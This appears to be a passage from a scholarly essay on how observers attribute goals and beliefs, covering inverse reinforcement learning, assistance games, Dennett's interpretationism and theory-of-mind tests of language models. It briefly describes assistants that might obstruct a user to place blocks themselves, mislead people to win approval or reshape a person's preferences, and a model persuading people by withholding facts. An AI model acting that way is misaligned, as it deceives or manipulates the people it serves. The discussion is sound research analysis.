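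Some imitators may represent goals anyway. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the next actions of simulated people building houses in the video game Minecraft. The network never saw the plans of the houses, so it had to rely on regularities in how the houses were being built. Laidlaw and colleagues think it thereby learned something about the structure of the builders' goals. This is plausible, but successful prediction alone does not establish it.

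Inverse reinforcement learning produces an explicit claim about the agent. Ng and Russell define its task as determining "the reward function being optimized" from measurements of an agent's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, and sometimes to each action, according to how good it is for the agent. It contains more information than a goal does. For example, it might give 5 for tea, 3 for a book and −1 for every corner on the way, which implies that Ruth would settle for a book if getting tea meant passing three more corners than getting the book. The estimate is wrong if her priorities are different, although the same behaviour usually fits many reward functions. Unlike the imitator, a program with this estimate would predict that she would turn right once the kettle had moved.

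*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a network that learns to predict agents' behaviour without being told how they plan. One part of ToMnet turns an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers that summarises the agent's character. A second part summarises what the agent has done in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do.

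In one experiment, agents moved around a grid with four coloured objects, and each agent strongly preferred one colour. ToMnet was given fragments of an agent's behaviour in other grids and predicted its behaviour in a new one. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited ToMnet's summary of each agent's character to two numbers and plotted them, the agents clustered by preferred colour, even when the network was trained only to predict the next step. The researchers then heavily penalised movement for a fifth of the agents, so these agents generally took the closest object. If an agent had travelled a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere. If it had taken a green object by the shortest path, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take something nearby.

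The summary therefore depends on what the agent prefers, not just on what it last picked up. It resembles goal tracking because it varies with the preferred object and guides predictions about that object, but nothing obvious in it represents the object as the agent's goal. Training rewarded ToMnet only for correct predictions of behaviour. If the summary gets its function from training, as teleosemantics would suggest, then a summary that put an agent in the wrong colour group still served its function whenever the predictions came out right, as Tom's did when he thought Nora wanted a plate. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that people's understanding of others should be measured by how useful it is for prediction and planning.

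ToMnet also predicted that an agent would go back for an object that had moved out of its sight. But Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train it on records of the agents' beliefs before it could report what an agent believed, and such records are much easier to obtain for artificial agents than for people.

Other researchers also label the goals. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network uses a partner's behaviour in a cooking game to assign a probability to each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion. It learns from correct labels supplied by the game. These labels determine what the network's output is checked against, as the heading did for the detective's guess.

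In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) argue that without labels for mental states, one can't tell whether a model has inferred a mental state or learned something that merely correlates with the behaviour. They therefore simulated pedestrians whose desires and beliefs they had set. Their network estimates what a pedestrian likes and which of 24 places the pedestrian thinks are open, then predicts the destination from both estimates and the current path. Replacing the estimated desires with a desire for another kind of place raised the predicted probability of such places by 34 percentage points on average.

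On pedestrians with unfamiliar combinations of beliefs, the network identified the destination 34% of the time halfway along the path, about the same as a Bayesian inverse planner. Over the whole path, its accuracy was 52%, while the inverse planner, which had been given a good model of how the pedestrians moved, reached 94%. The network was poor at identifying the places that pedestrians wrongly thought were closed. Labels gave its belief estimate a clear standard of correctness, but a version without that estimate predicted destinations about as well.

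A system may even predict behaviour better without attributing goals. The method in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write short programs that would produce the observed behaviour. It does not reason about goals or beliefs, yet its predictions were up to 50% more accurate than those of other methods, including inverse planning. A machine may therefore not need to attribute goals if prediction is all that matters.

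### Helping with a goal the machine does not know

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a machine meant to help someone should not infer the person's reward function and then pursue it as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". The robot should make coffee for the person who wants it.

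Their proposal, now known as an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, whatever θ turns out to be. The robot also forms an estimate of θ, which is theoretical in the sense used here because it is meant to match what the human wants. The objective is practical, and outcomes satisfy it to a greater or lesser degree.

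In one of their examples, θ is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is θ for each paperclip plus 1 − θ for each staple. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely and assumes that the human just makes the most valuable pair. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is below 0.5. The remaining values average 0.25, and the robot does best to act as if that were the true value, so it makes 90 staples.

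| True value of θ | Is the estimate of 0.25 correct? | Reward for 90 staples | Reward for 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | yes | 67.5 | 50 |
| 0.40 | no | 54 | 50 |
| 0.49 | no | 45.9 | 50 |

When θ is 0.40, the robot's estimate is wrong but still leads to the best choice, whereas the same estimate leads to a worse choice when θ is 0.49. Even with a correct estimate, the robot might fail because it runs out of wire after ten staples. In simulations of a navigation task with 500 different sets of preferences, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly found that the error in the robot's estimate was only weakly related to how much reward the robot lost by relying on it.

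The human can also choose her actions to correct the estimate. If θ is 0.49, making one of each item instead of two staples loses her 0.02, but the robot will then conclude that θ is 0.5 and make 50 of each, which gains her 4.1. An observer who assumes that she is simply making the items she likes best will then slightly misjudge what she wants.

A robot with the right objective can fail badly if it interprets people too simply. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The human wants either an L or another shape. From the two blocks already in place, the L can continue upwards or sideways, but the other shape can continue only sideways. Let b be the probability that the robot initially gives to the other shape. If the human places a block sideways, a robot that assumes she is simply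 building efficiently raises this probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), because someone building an L would also place the block sideways half the time.

Suppose she wants the other shape and b is 0.3. Her sideways move raises the probability that she wants it to only 0.46, so the robot still considers the L more likely and finishes it. If she places a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants an L. Whenever b is below one third, she cannot prevent the L at this point. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that expects her to choose moves that reveal her goal. If she wanted an L, she would build upwards, because that move is unambiguous, so the robot can now infer from a sideways move that she wants the other shape. This changes how the robot estimates her goal but leaves its objective the same.

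Until recently, assistance games involved a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has more than 10^400, one for each house a person might want to build. Their assistant, AssistanceZero, learns to predict what the house will look like and what the person will do next, and uses both predictions to plan its moves. With a simulated person, it built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. The two assistants also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison does not isolate the value of representing goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that such systems work well in experiments, but that finding algorithms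 that provably learn optimal play has remained an open problem.

AssistanceZero built the walls of one house too high. When the player broke a block, it inferred the right height and removed the rest of the extra blocks itself. The player's action was evidence that its estimate was wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own correct moves, to make learning easier. They warn that this could be dangerous because such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Even if its estimate of the house were perfect, its objective would no longer be to help.

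Training on human approval instead makes approval the objective, so an assistant can earn reward by misleading a person about the result of its actions. In an assistance game, misleading the person gains the assistant nothing, because its reward depends on what the person actually wants.

A machine could also treat its estimate of θ as something to bring about. If it estimates that a person prefers staples, it should revise that estimate on learning that the person prefers paperclips. A machine that confused the estimate with its objective might instead try to make the person prefer staples, which would make the estimate true. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition excludes this by assuming that θ never changes, but people's preferences do change. Someone given 90 staples may find uses for them and come to prefer them.

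## Whether there is a fact about the goal for the observer to get right

A robot's estimate that a person prefers staples can be correct only if something about that person makes it correct. So far, "A's goal is that p" has counted as true if and only if A has a goal state directed at p. This assumes that agents have such states and that each state is directed at one outcome rather than another. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt this. If they are right, there may sometimes be no fact about an agent's goal for an observer to get right or wrong.

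### Realism and interpretationism

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, contrasts two views of belief, which also apply to goals. For a realist, having a belief is like having a virus. It is a fact about what is inside the person, and an observer can make good guesses about it that a better science of the brain could check. A realist will say that "Nora wants a cup" is true because of a state inside Nora. For an interpretationist, having a belief is more like having style or talent, and whether someone has it depends partly on what the person asking is interested in.

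Dennett tries to combine the two views. His account starts from a method of prediction he calls the intentional stance. An observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. On his view, if this method reliably predicts a wide variety of something's behaviour, that thing really does have beliefs and desires, and they are the ones in the interpretation that predicts best. So Nora wants a cup if the interpretation that best predicts her behaviour includes that desire.

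This view seems to attribute goals to too many things. A lectern, for example, behaves as a rational agent would if its only desire were to stay where it is. Dennett answers that this interpretation gives us no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit.

An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning goals, and Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict people in the same way, from physics alone. This raises the question of whether people have goals only for observers less clever than the Martians. Dennett replies that adopting the intentional stance is a choice, but whether it would succeed is "perfectly objective". He argues that Martians who predicted every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order would still miss something if they did not see that many other movements would have placed the same order.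 This is close to Ward's condition that a directive state can bring about one outcome through different behaviours, but Ward requires an inner state, whereas Dennett starts from the pattern in the behaviour.

Dennett once called his view instrumentalism, which suggests that goals are only useful fictions. Stich writes in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett later considered the label a tactical error and counted himself a sort of realist.

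For very simple systems, the intentional stance does not settle what the goal is. The same thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently, so nothing in the device itself makes warmth its goal. If it could also see people shivering, buy its own fuel and check the windows for draughts, it would be hard to find any other job it could do. Dennett thinks a complex enough system has only one workable interpretation in practice, though others are always possible in principle.

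### Real patterns and rival interpretations

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anybody has found that description. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the picture shows five black bars with nine dots out of place, the sender can describe the bars and list the nine exceptions at about 10 bits each, which is much shorter.

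Goals can be patterns of this kind even when nothing is hidden. In John Conway's Game of Life, one simple rule turns the squares of a grid on and off, and a large enough arrangement of squares could play chess. An observer could predict its moves perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of squares, or could predict its likely next move with far less work, but with some errors, by treating it as trying to win. Dennett adds that people can get rich by betting on real patterns, whereas astrologers make money only by selling their predictions, not by betting on them.

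Dennett holds that two different interpretations of the same person can both describe real patterns, and that no deeper fact makes one of them the account of what that person really believes and wants. He imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Each expects to be wrong some of the time and treats those failures as noise. If both are right in 80 of 100 cases, both are wrong in 6, and each is right alone in 7, then each has 87 successes. If there is also no pattern in which of them is right when the other is wrong, neither can use the other's successes to improve.

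This goes further than the measurement view, which allows two correct attributions to differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Brown and Jones sometimes make conflicting predictions, which the two temperature scales never do. A realist like Jerry Fodor expects the pattern to be clearer in the structures of the brain, and would look there to decide which attribution is correct. Dennett replies that orderly behaviour need not come from an equally orderly process inside. It could be the combined effect of many small processes, none of which has the form of a belief or a goal.

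Dennett's claim is easy to exaggerate, because most rival interpretations are not equally good. An interpreter who has to invent ever stranger beliefs for Ella to explain away failed predictions is wrong, and Dennett considers radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings.

### Behavioural and mechanistic tests for goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to measure whether a system, such as a language model, is pursuing a goal. Behavioural tests compare what the system does with what would serve the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard concentrate on a definition from MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in which a system's decisions are directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict them well by assuming the system is optimising for that goal. A mouse that heads steadily for the cheese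 in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and the measure gives every mouse a score of zero, including one that is searching hard. Anscombe's man who looks for shark tackle in Oxford would also score zero, for the same reason. A test in a maze that does contain cheese might distinguish the searching mouse from the wandering one. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a later method, which first estimates what a system can do, could in theory handle such cases.

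They find it harder to say how finely a test should specify a goal. A tennis player may want to win the match, win it by a certain margin, or win it within a certain time. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? If one description of a goal lists n conditions and another adds one more, the same behaviour may fit both.

Some of these questions have answers. If the player can either secure a narrow win by playing safely or risk losing for a chance at a wider one, her choice is evidence of which she wants. If a narrow win would fully satisfy her, her goal is to win, and the claim that she wants to win by two sets is false. But there may be no answer to whether her goal includes a condition that she has never considered and that would not affect anything she did. Her goal would then be partly vague, but it would still be false that she is trying to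 lose.

Mechanistic tests look for the goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

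This is weak evidence against realism. The networks only sorted data points, so it is doubtful that they had goals. Running each network on data from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned, so the classifier may have missed a real difference. Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the values that change as it runs, instead of its fixed weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines this method with behavioural tests.

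A stronger point is that the content of a goal may depend on things outside the agent. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They also cite a 2024 study in which El-Gaby and colleagues found that mice represent their progress through a task and need not represent the goal explicitly. This is a problem for a realist who expects the brain to contain a separate label for each goal, but less so for teleosemantics, according to which a state's history and surroundings help determine what it is about.

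### Truth relative to a model

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure". In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system, and several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the broader claim that whether something is an agent at all depends on prior choices, such as where to draw the boundary between it and its environment. The paper describes these choices as arbitrary.

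*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. But facts can be relative. If a train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, someone who says she is moving at 50 relative to the ground is wrong.

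Attributions of goals could work in the same way. Let M be a model that includes a list of possible goals. "Relative to M, A's goal is that p" would then be true if and only if p is the goal on M's list that best predicts what A does. If M lists only tea and a book, Ruth's goal relative to M may be tea. Relative to a larger model that also lists letting the cat out, her goal may be to let the cat out. Both statements have truth conditions, and an observer who miscalculates can get either of them wrong.

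The drawback of this proposal is that observers with different models no longer contradict each other. If Ruth got up to let the cat out, an observer who considered only tea and a book has made a mistake that the relative statement leaves out. A defender can say that the larger model is better because it predicts more of what Ruth does, but then the choice of model is not wholly arbitrary. Like the comparison with temperature, the one with speed is imperfect, because nobody has an exact rule for converting goals from one model to another.

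Rajcic and Søgaard's argument therefore does not remove truth conditions, but it does give a reason to state the model along with the goal. An attribution would lack a definite truth condition only if it needed a model and did not specify one, even implicitly.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, gives these doubts a mathematical form. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, optimal, so it fits whatever Ruth does. Doubling all her rewards leaves the same policies optimal. If she chooses with some randomness, as in the earlier formula exp(βV), doubling V changes her behaviour, but halving β cancels the change.

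Other differences are less obvious. Suppose Ruth can turn left to the kitchen or right to the study, and in either room she can take what is there or leave with nothing. The table shows two reward functions for her.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left at the desk | 0 | 5 |
| Turning right at the desk | 0 | 3 |
| Making tea in the kitchen | 5 | 0 |
| Leaving the kitchen with nothing | 0 | −5 |
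| Taking a book in the study | 3 | 0 |
| Leaving the study with nothing | 0 | −3 |

Every complete route has the same total under both. Turning left and making tea gives 5, turning right and taking a book gives 3, and leaving with nothing gives 0. Because the totals match, watching Ruth in these surroundings could never show whether she values tea or turning left.

In general, a reward r gives the same behaviour as

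r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s is the present situation, a the action, s′ the next situation, γ the discount for delay, E the average over what may happen next, and h any function that assigns a number to each situation. In the table, γ is 1 and h is 5 for the kitchen, 3 for the study and 0 elsewhere. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds that, for noisily rational agents, every reward that produces the same behaviour has this form.

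Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that such rewards can lead to different predictions when the surroundings change. If the kitchen and the study swap places, Ruth will turn right, to the tea, under reward A, but still left under reward B. They also report that some predictions are the same under either reward. If the rooms stay where they are and someone offers Ruth 3 extra for taking a book, she will turn right under both. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that the ambiguity does no harm where all the remaining rewards serve the purpose equally well.

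### Assumptions that restore an answer

Ruth chooses between two actions in each of three places, so the observer has six rewards to find. Her choices supply only three independent numbers, because the probabilities of the two actions in each place add up to 1. One solution is to assume that the reward for one action in each place, called the anchor action, is already known. If the observer also knows how Ruth discounts delay and what she expects each action to lead to, they can then work out the other three rewards.

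*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) proves that this gives a unique answer. It also points out that the choice of anchor does not affect the optimal policy, so behaviour in the same surroundings cannot show that the anchor is wrong. If the observer assumes that turning left and leaving either room with nothing are each worth 0, it infers reward A. If it assumes that these actions are worth 5, −5 and −3, it infers reward B. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. An observer can instead assume that the reward follows a known formula with only a few unknown numbers, but the formula may be wrong too.

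A better solution is to collect more evidence. Cao and colleagues proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition the environments must meet. With n situations, there are 2n unknown values, n for each environment, and the equations must determine all but one of them. Amin and Singh show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an observer who can design the environments can recover as much of the reward as is theoretically possible with a small number of experiments. In Ruth's case, swapping the rooms once would be enough to separate A from B.

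The swap works only if Ruth knows about it, since otherwise she will turn left under either reward. Economists often avoid this problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that people have correct beliefs about what their actions will lead to.

Conversely, one can infer unknown beliefs from a known reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves, assuming that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. That assumption is reasonable, but it settles in advance whether players want only to win or also care how they win.

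### Agents of unknown rationality

All these results assume that the agent always or usually chooses the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy π completely and looks for a pair such that p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because a planner can return π whatever reward function it is given.

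Suppose that Ruth always makes tea. At least four pairs fit:

- She likes tea best and does what she likes best.
- She likes tea least and does what she likes least.
- She likes nothing, and her planner produces tea-making regardless.
- Her reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for everything else, and she takes the highest immediate reward.

Observing an agent in new environments does not help to tell whether it maximises R or minimises −R. The behaviour is the same in every environment, because negating R and switching from maximising to minimising cancel out.

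Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair also fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A short program can turn π into the pair with no preferences, or into the pair that rewards whatever Ruth does, so these are among the simplest pairs that fit. Changing both signs takes only a few extra steps, so R and −R are about equally simple.

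They then argue that a sensible account of a real person is more complicated than these. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this last step informally, as a conjecture. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone.

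### Missing evidence and missing facts

This does not show that Ruth has no preferences. Even if no evidence could tell an observer what she prefers, there could still be a fact about it. In the choice between rewards A and B, there is a fact to find, and swapping the rooms could provide the evidence to decide it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations become unmanageable when several agents influence one another, but this too concerns only what observers can measure, and they say themselves that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

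Doubling all the rewards, by contrast, expresses the same preferences in different numbers, so there is no fact about which numbers are right. This holds unless someone gives the units a further meaning, such as by using them to compare two people.

The case of R and −R depends on what a reward is. In a computer program, maximising a score and minimising a cost may be the same procedure with the signs reversed. In a person, R might stand for what she enjoys, and a woman who loves tea really differs from one who hates it but always does what she hates. This difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, but it may not matter to an observer who wants to know only the goal of her action. Both women go to the kettle, look for another if it is broken, and stop when the tea is ready, so both direct their actions at getting tea.

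Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that no behaviour could decide between the pairs, but it does not rule out evidence from inside the agent. If changing some state in Ruth's brain changed which drink she made, for instance, that would count against a planner that ignores rewards. The conclusion that there is no fact about the goal also requires a premise such as interpretationism, the view that having a goal consists in fitting a pattern of behaviour. A realist can accept the theorem and still hold that there is a fact about the goal, which behaviour alone cannot settle.

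Even an interpretationist need not treat all four pairs as equally good. An observer has to know what Ruth will do before writing down a reward for whatever she does, so that reward is no more help in predicting her behavior than a desire to stay put is in predicting the lectern's. The hypothesis that she wants tea lets an observer predict what she will do when the kettle is moved.

The case of Ella gives the most direct support to the claim that there is sometimes no fact about an agent's goal, but it too relies on Dennett's view that no inner fact would settle which of the two best interpretations is correct. If he is right, "Ella wants the steak" may be neither true nor false when her two best interpreters disagree about it. When they agree, a third observer can still be wrong about what she wants.

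## What would show that a language model attributes goals and beliefs

A language model's information about an agent usually comes only from text. Suppose it reads that Iris wants the boathouse key, which she left in a drawer. While she is out, her brother Noel moves the key to his coat pocket. The story continues, "When Iris comes back, she looks in the", and a good model will add "drawer". Because Iris's goal is stated in the story, the sentence "Iris wants the key" is true of the story whatever goes on inside the model that writes it. It is harder to find out whether anything inside the model represents her goal.

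### Predicting, attributing and pursuing

A model that reads about Iris may only predict the text that follows, or it may also represent that Iris wants the key, which would be goal attribution. If the model controls something that could fetch the key, it may pursue the key as its own goal.

Language models first learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, but this does not rule out their attributing goals and beliefs. Representing what Iris wants might be a good way to predict what she does next. Critics sometimes conclude from this training that predicting tokens is all the models ever do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy, because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. However, a correct prediction is weak evidence that a model represents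 what Iris wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a model can answer correctly without attributing a belief to anyone, if it has simply learned to expect a character to search the last place she saw the object.

Testing the model on changed versions of the story provides better evidence. If Iris finds a spare key in her bag, a model that represents her goal should predict that she will stop looking. If Noel wants the key and Iris doesn't, it should predict that Noel will look for it. Rewording the story without changing the facts should not change the predictions. A model that relies on the usual pattern of such stories may predict every time that Iris will go to the drawer. Still, a model that had learned enough patterns could answer any particular set of questions correctly, so evidence from inside the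 model matters too.

Evidence that a model pursues a goal has to come from what it does when it can act. Suppose it controls a household robot and its task is to wash the dishes. If the robot leaves the sink to look for the key, and tries another route when a door is locked, getting the key seems to be its goal. It might only be helping Iris, but then it should stop once she has the spare, whereas a robot that pursued the key for itself would keep looking.

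### Stories with altered wording

Early results were mixed. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do. Ullman had shown in 2023 that the older GPT-3.5 often failed when a small change removed the false belief. In a standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the label should no longer mislead her.

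De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories following Ullman's principles, so that the models could not have seen them in training. They scored the models' answers and the reasons given for them. Over 14 questions, Claude averaged 0.71 out of 1 when it reasoned before answering and 0.50 when it did not. GPT-5 averaged 0.68.

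On four of the questions, nearly every model answered wrongly. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Because the flower is on top of the suitcase and not inside it, Adu should presumably see it when he returns. But Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they cannot picture the scene. Claude's description of the story suggests another explanation, that it had matched the story to a familiar type. These models are no longer the latest, and newer ones may do better.

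The same study covers intentions, which are closer to goals. In the Strange Stories test, a model has to explain why a character says something that isn't literally true. All the models got full marks for stories about lies, pretending, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings, and GPT-5 also got full marks for sarcasm and double bluff. In one story, a father walks into a kitchen covered in flour and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but answered that he hadn't noticed the mess. These stories came from an existing set of tests, so the models may have benefited from seeing similar ones.

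In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 openly available models 192 short passages that ended just before the name of a place, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two possible places. Only 14 models gave probabilities that depended reliably on whether the character had seen the object move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models did better, but all the models tested were small compared with leading systems.

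Both people and models were more inclined to attribute a false belief when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the". The effect in people was within the range found in the models, so the statistics of language could in principle explain it. Those statistics could not fully explain how strongly people responded to what John had seen, since no model responded as strongly.

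### Acting on what another agent knows and wants

A model that only answers questions about a character never has to use what it represents to get something done. The task in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) requires this, because the model must make characters believe certain things without talking to them. It can only move people and objects between rooms and containers or change an object's state. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, it might let him see her there, send him out, and then move her.

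GPT-5 succeeded at about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than people, although its performance varied more with the setting. Some tasks involved beliefs about beliefs, such as giving one character a false belief about what another believes. All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, as people were. To produce a false belief, a model must distinguish what the character believes from where things really are, and both from its own task. But the characters take no actions, so the model never has to work out what any of them wants.

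Moore and colleagues' task does involve what someone wants. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. The target is a simple program with fixed preferences, and it chooses the proposal that best fits those preferences given what it knows. The persuader must reveal two specific facts and withhold others, because a target that knows everything will choose a different proposal. In one condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and prefers, while in the other, the persuader has to ask and the target answers truthfully.

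OpenAI's 2025 model o3 succeeded in 65% of games when it could see the target's knowledge and preferences, but in only 6%, no better than chance, when it had to ask. People succeeded in 22% of games when they could see this information and 29% when they had to ask. When o3 had to ask, it asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 associates mental states with behaviour but lacks a causal understanding of them. They add that difficulty planning over several steps, or dealing with a target who shares little information, could produce the same result.

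In a second experiment, people played the target's part, and o3 persuaded them in 51% of the games in which it had to ask, compared with 34% for human persuaders. People may volunteer information or respond to rhetoric, so persuading them is not good evidence that a model has identified their preferences.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested whether models adjust to a particular opponent. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, each player played 40 rounds against each of three programs, which reasoned to different depths about what the player would do. GPT-5 adapted its own depth of reasoning to each opponent and did better than people. It was responding to evidence about an agent, but that evidence concerned how the opponent reasoned, since the rules of the game already settled what the opponent was trying to do.

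Their other game shows that a good score can be misleading. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, playing the employee, averaged 14.2 points a round. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice first, its average rose to 22.4, although its predictions were right less often than chance. The model scored higher with a procedure that involved being wrong about the other agent, much as Tom pulled in his chair in time while mistaken about what Nora wanted.

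### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something about a text from the activations in a model's layers, the successive stages of its processing. If a probe can predict from the activations alone whether Iris has a false belief, the activations carry information about her belief.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the activations of two small models as they processed false-belief stories. Steering the models, by pushing their activations in the direction the probes had found, changed their performance even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. Bortoletto and colleagues found that larger models represented beliefs more reliably. But irrelevant changes to the prompt disturbed the representations of other people's beliefs much more than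 those of the actual situation. The models' internal representations of beliefs thus seem to be fragile, as their answers are. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes could also separate true from false beliefs in models that process video.

For goals, the most relevant work is *CoSToM* (2026), which looks for a speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions in a language model's activations. It uses two copies of one model. The first processes a dialogue, and the second receives activations from one of the first copy's layers and answers questions about the speaker. If the second copy correctly identifies what the speaker wants, that layer must contain enough information to infer it. But the second copy is also a capable language model, so it might infer the desire from information about what the speaker said, even if nothing in the first copy represented the desire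 itself.

More generally, probes can show that information is present in a model but not that the model uses it, as Millière and Buckner explain. To establish that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change. Even if the model then scores better, they can't tell from the score what they have changed. For example, *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025) describes steering a small model on questions about beliefs and links the effect to changes in emotional processing.

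### Changing the activations and the answers

The most detailed account of how a model ties a belief to a person comes from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one of their stories, Bob fills a container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model then has to say what Carla believes her container holds. Prakash and colleagues propose that it does so in three steps:

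1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. It stores the marks for the character and the object together with the mark for the drink. When the question mentions Carla and her container, it uses their marks to find the mark for the right drink.
3. It uses that mark to look back in the text and retrieve the word "coffee".

The researchers tested this on Llama-3-70B by copying activations from one story into another. In the story they copied from, the right answer was "tea", which was also the first drink mentioned. In the story they copied into, the first drink was "beer", which was not the right answer. If the copied activations already contained the word "tea", the model should have answered "tea". With activations from the middle layers, it answered "beer", so these layers seem to carry something like "the first drink". With activations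 from later layers, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

The stored combination of character, object and drink closely resembles one of Butterfill and Apperly's registrations. It may be even simpler, because it could just be a record of what Carla did. Prakash and colleagues have some evidence against this. When the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses another mechanism to add what she did to what he knows. They did not test whether this mechanism has the same limit as registrations, which cannot distinguish Superman from Clark Kent.

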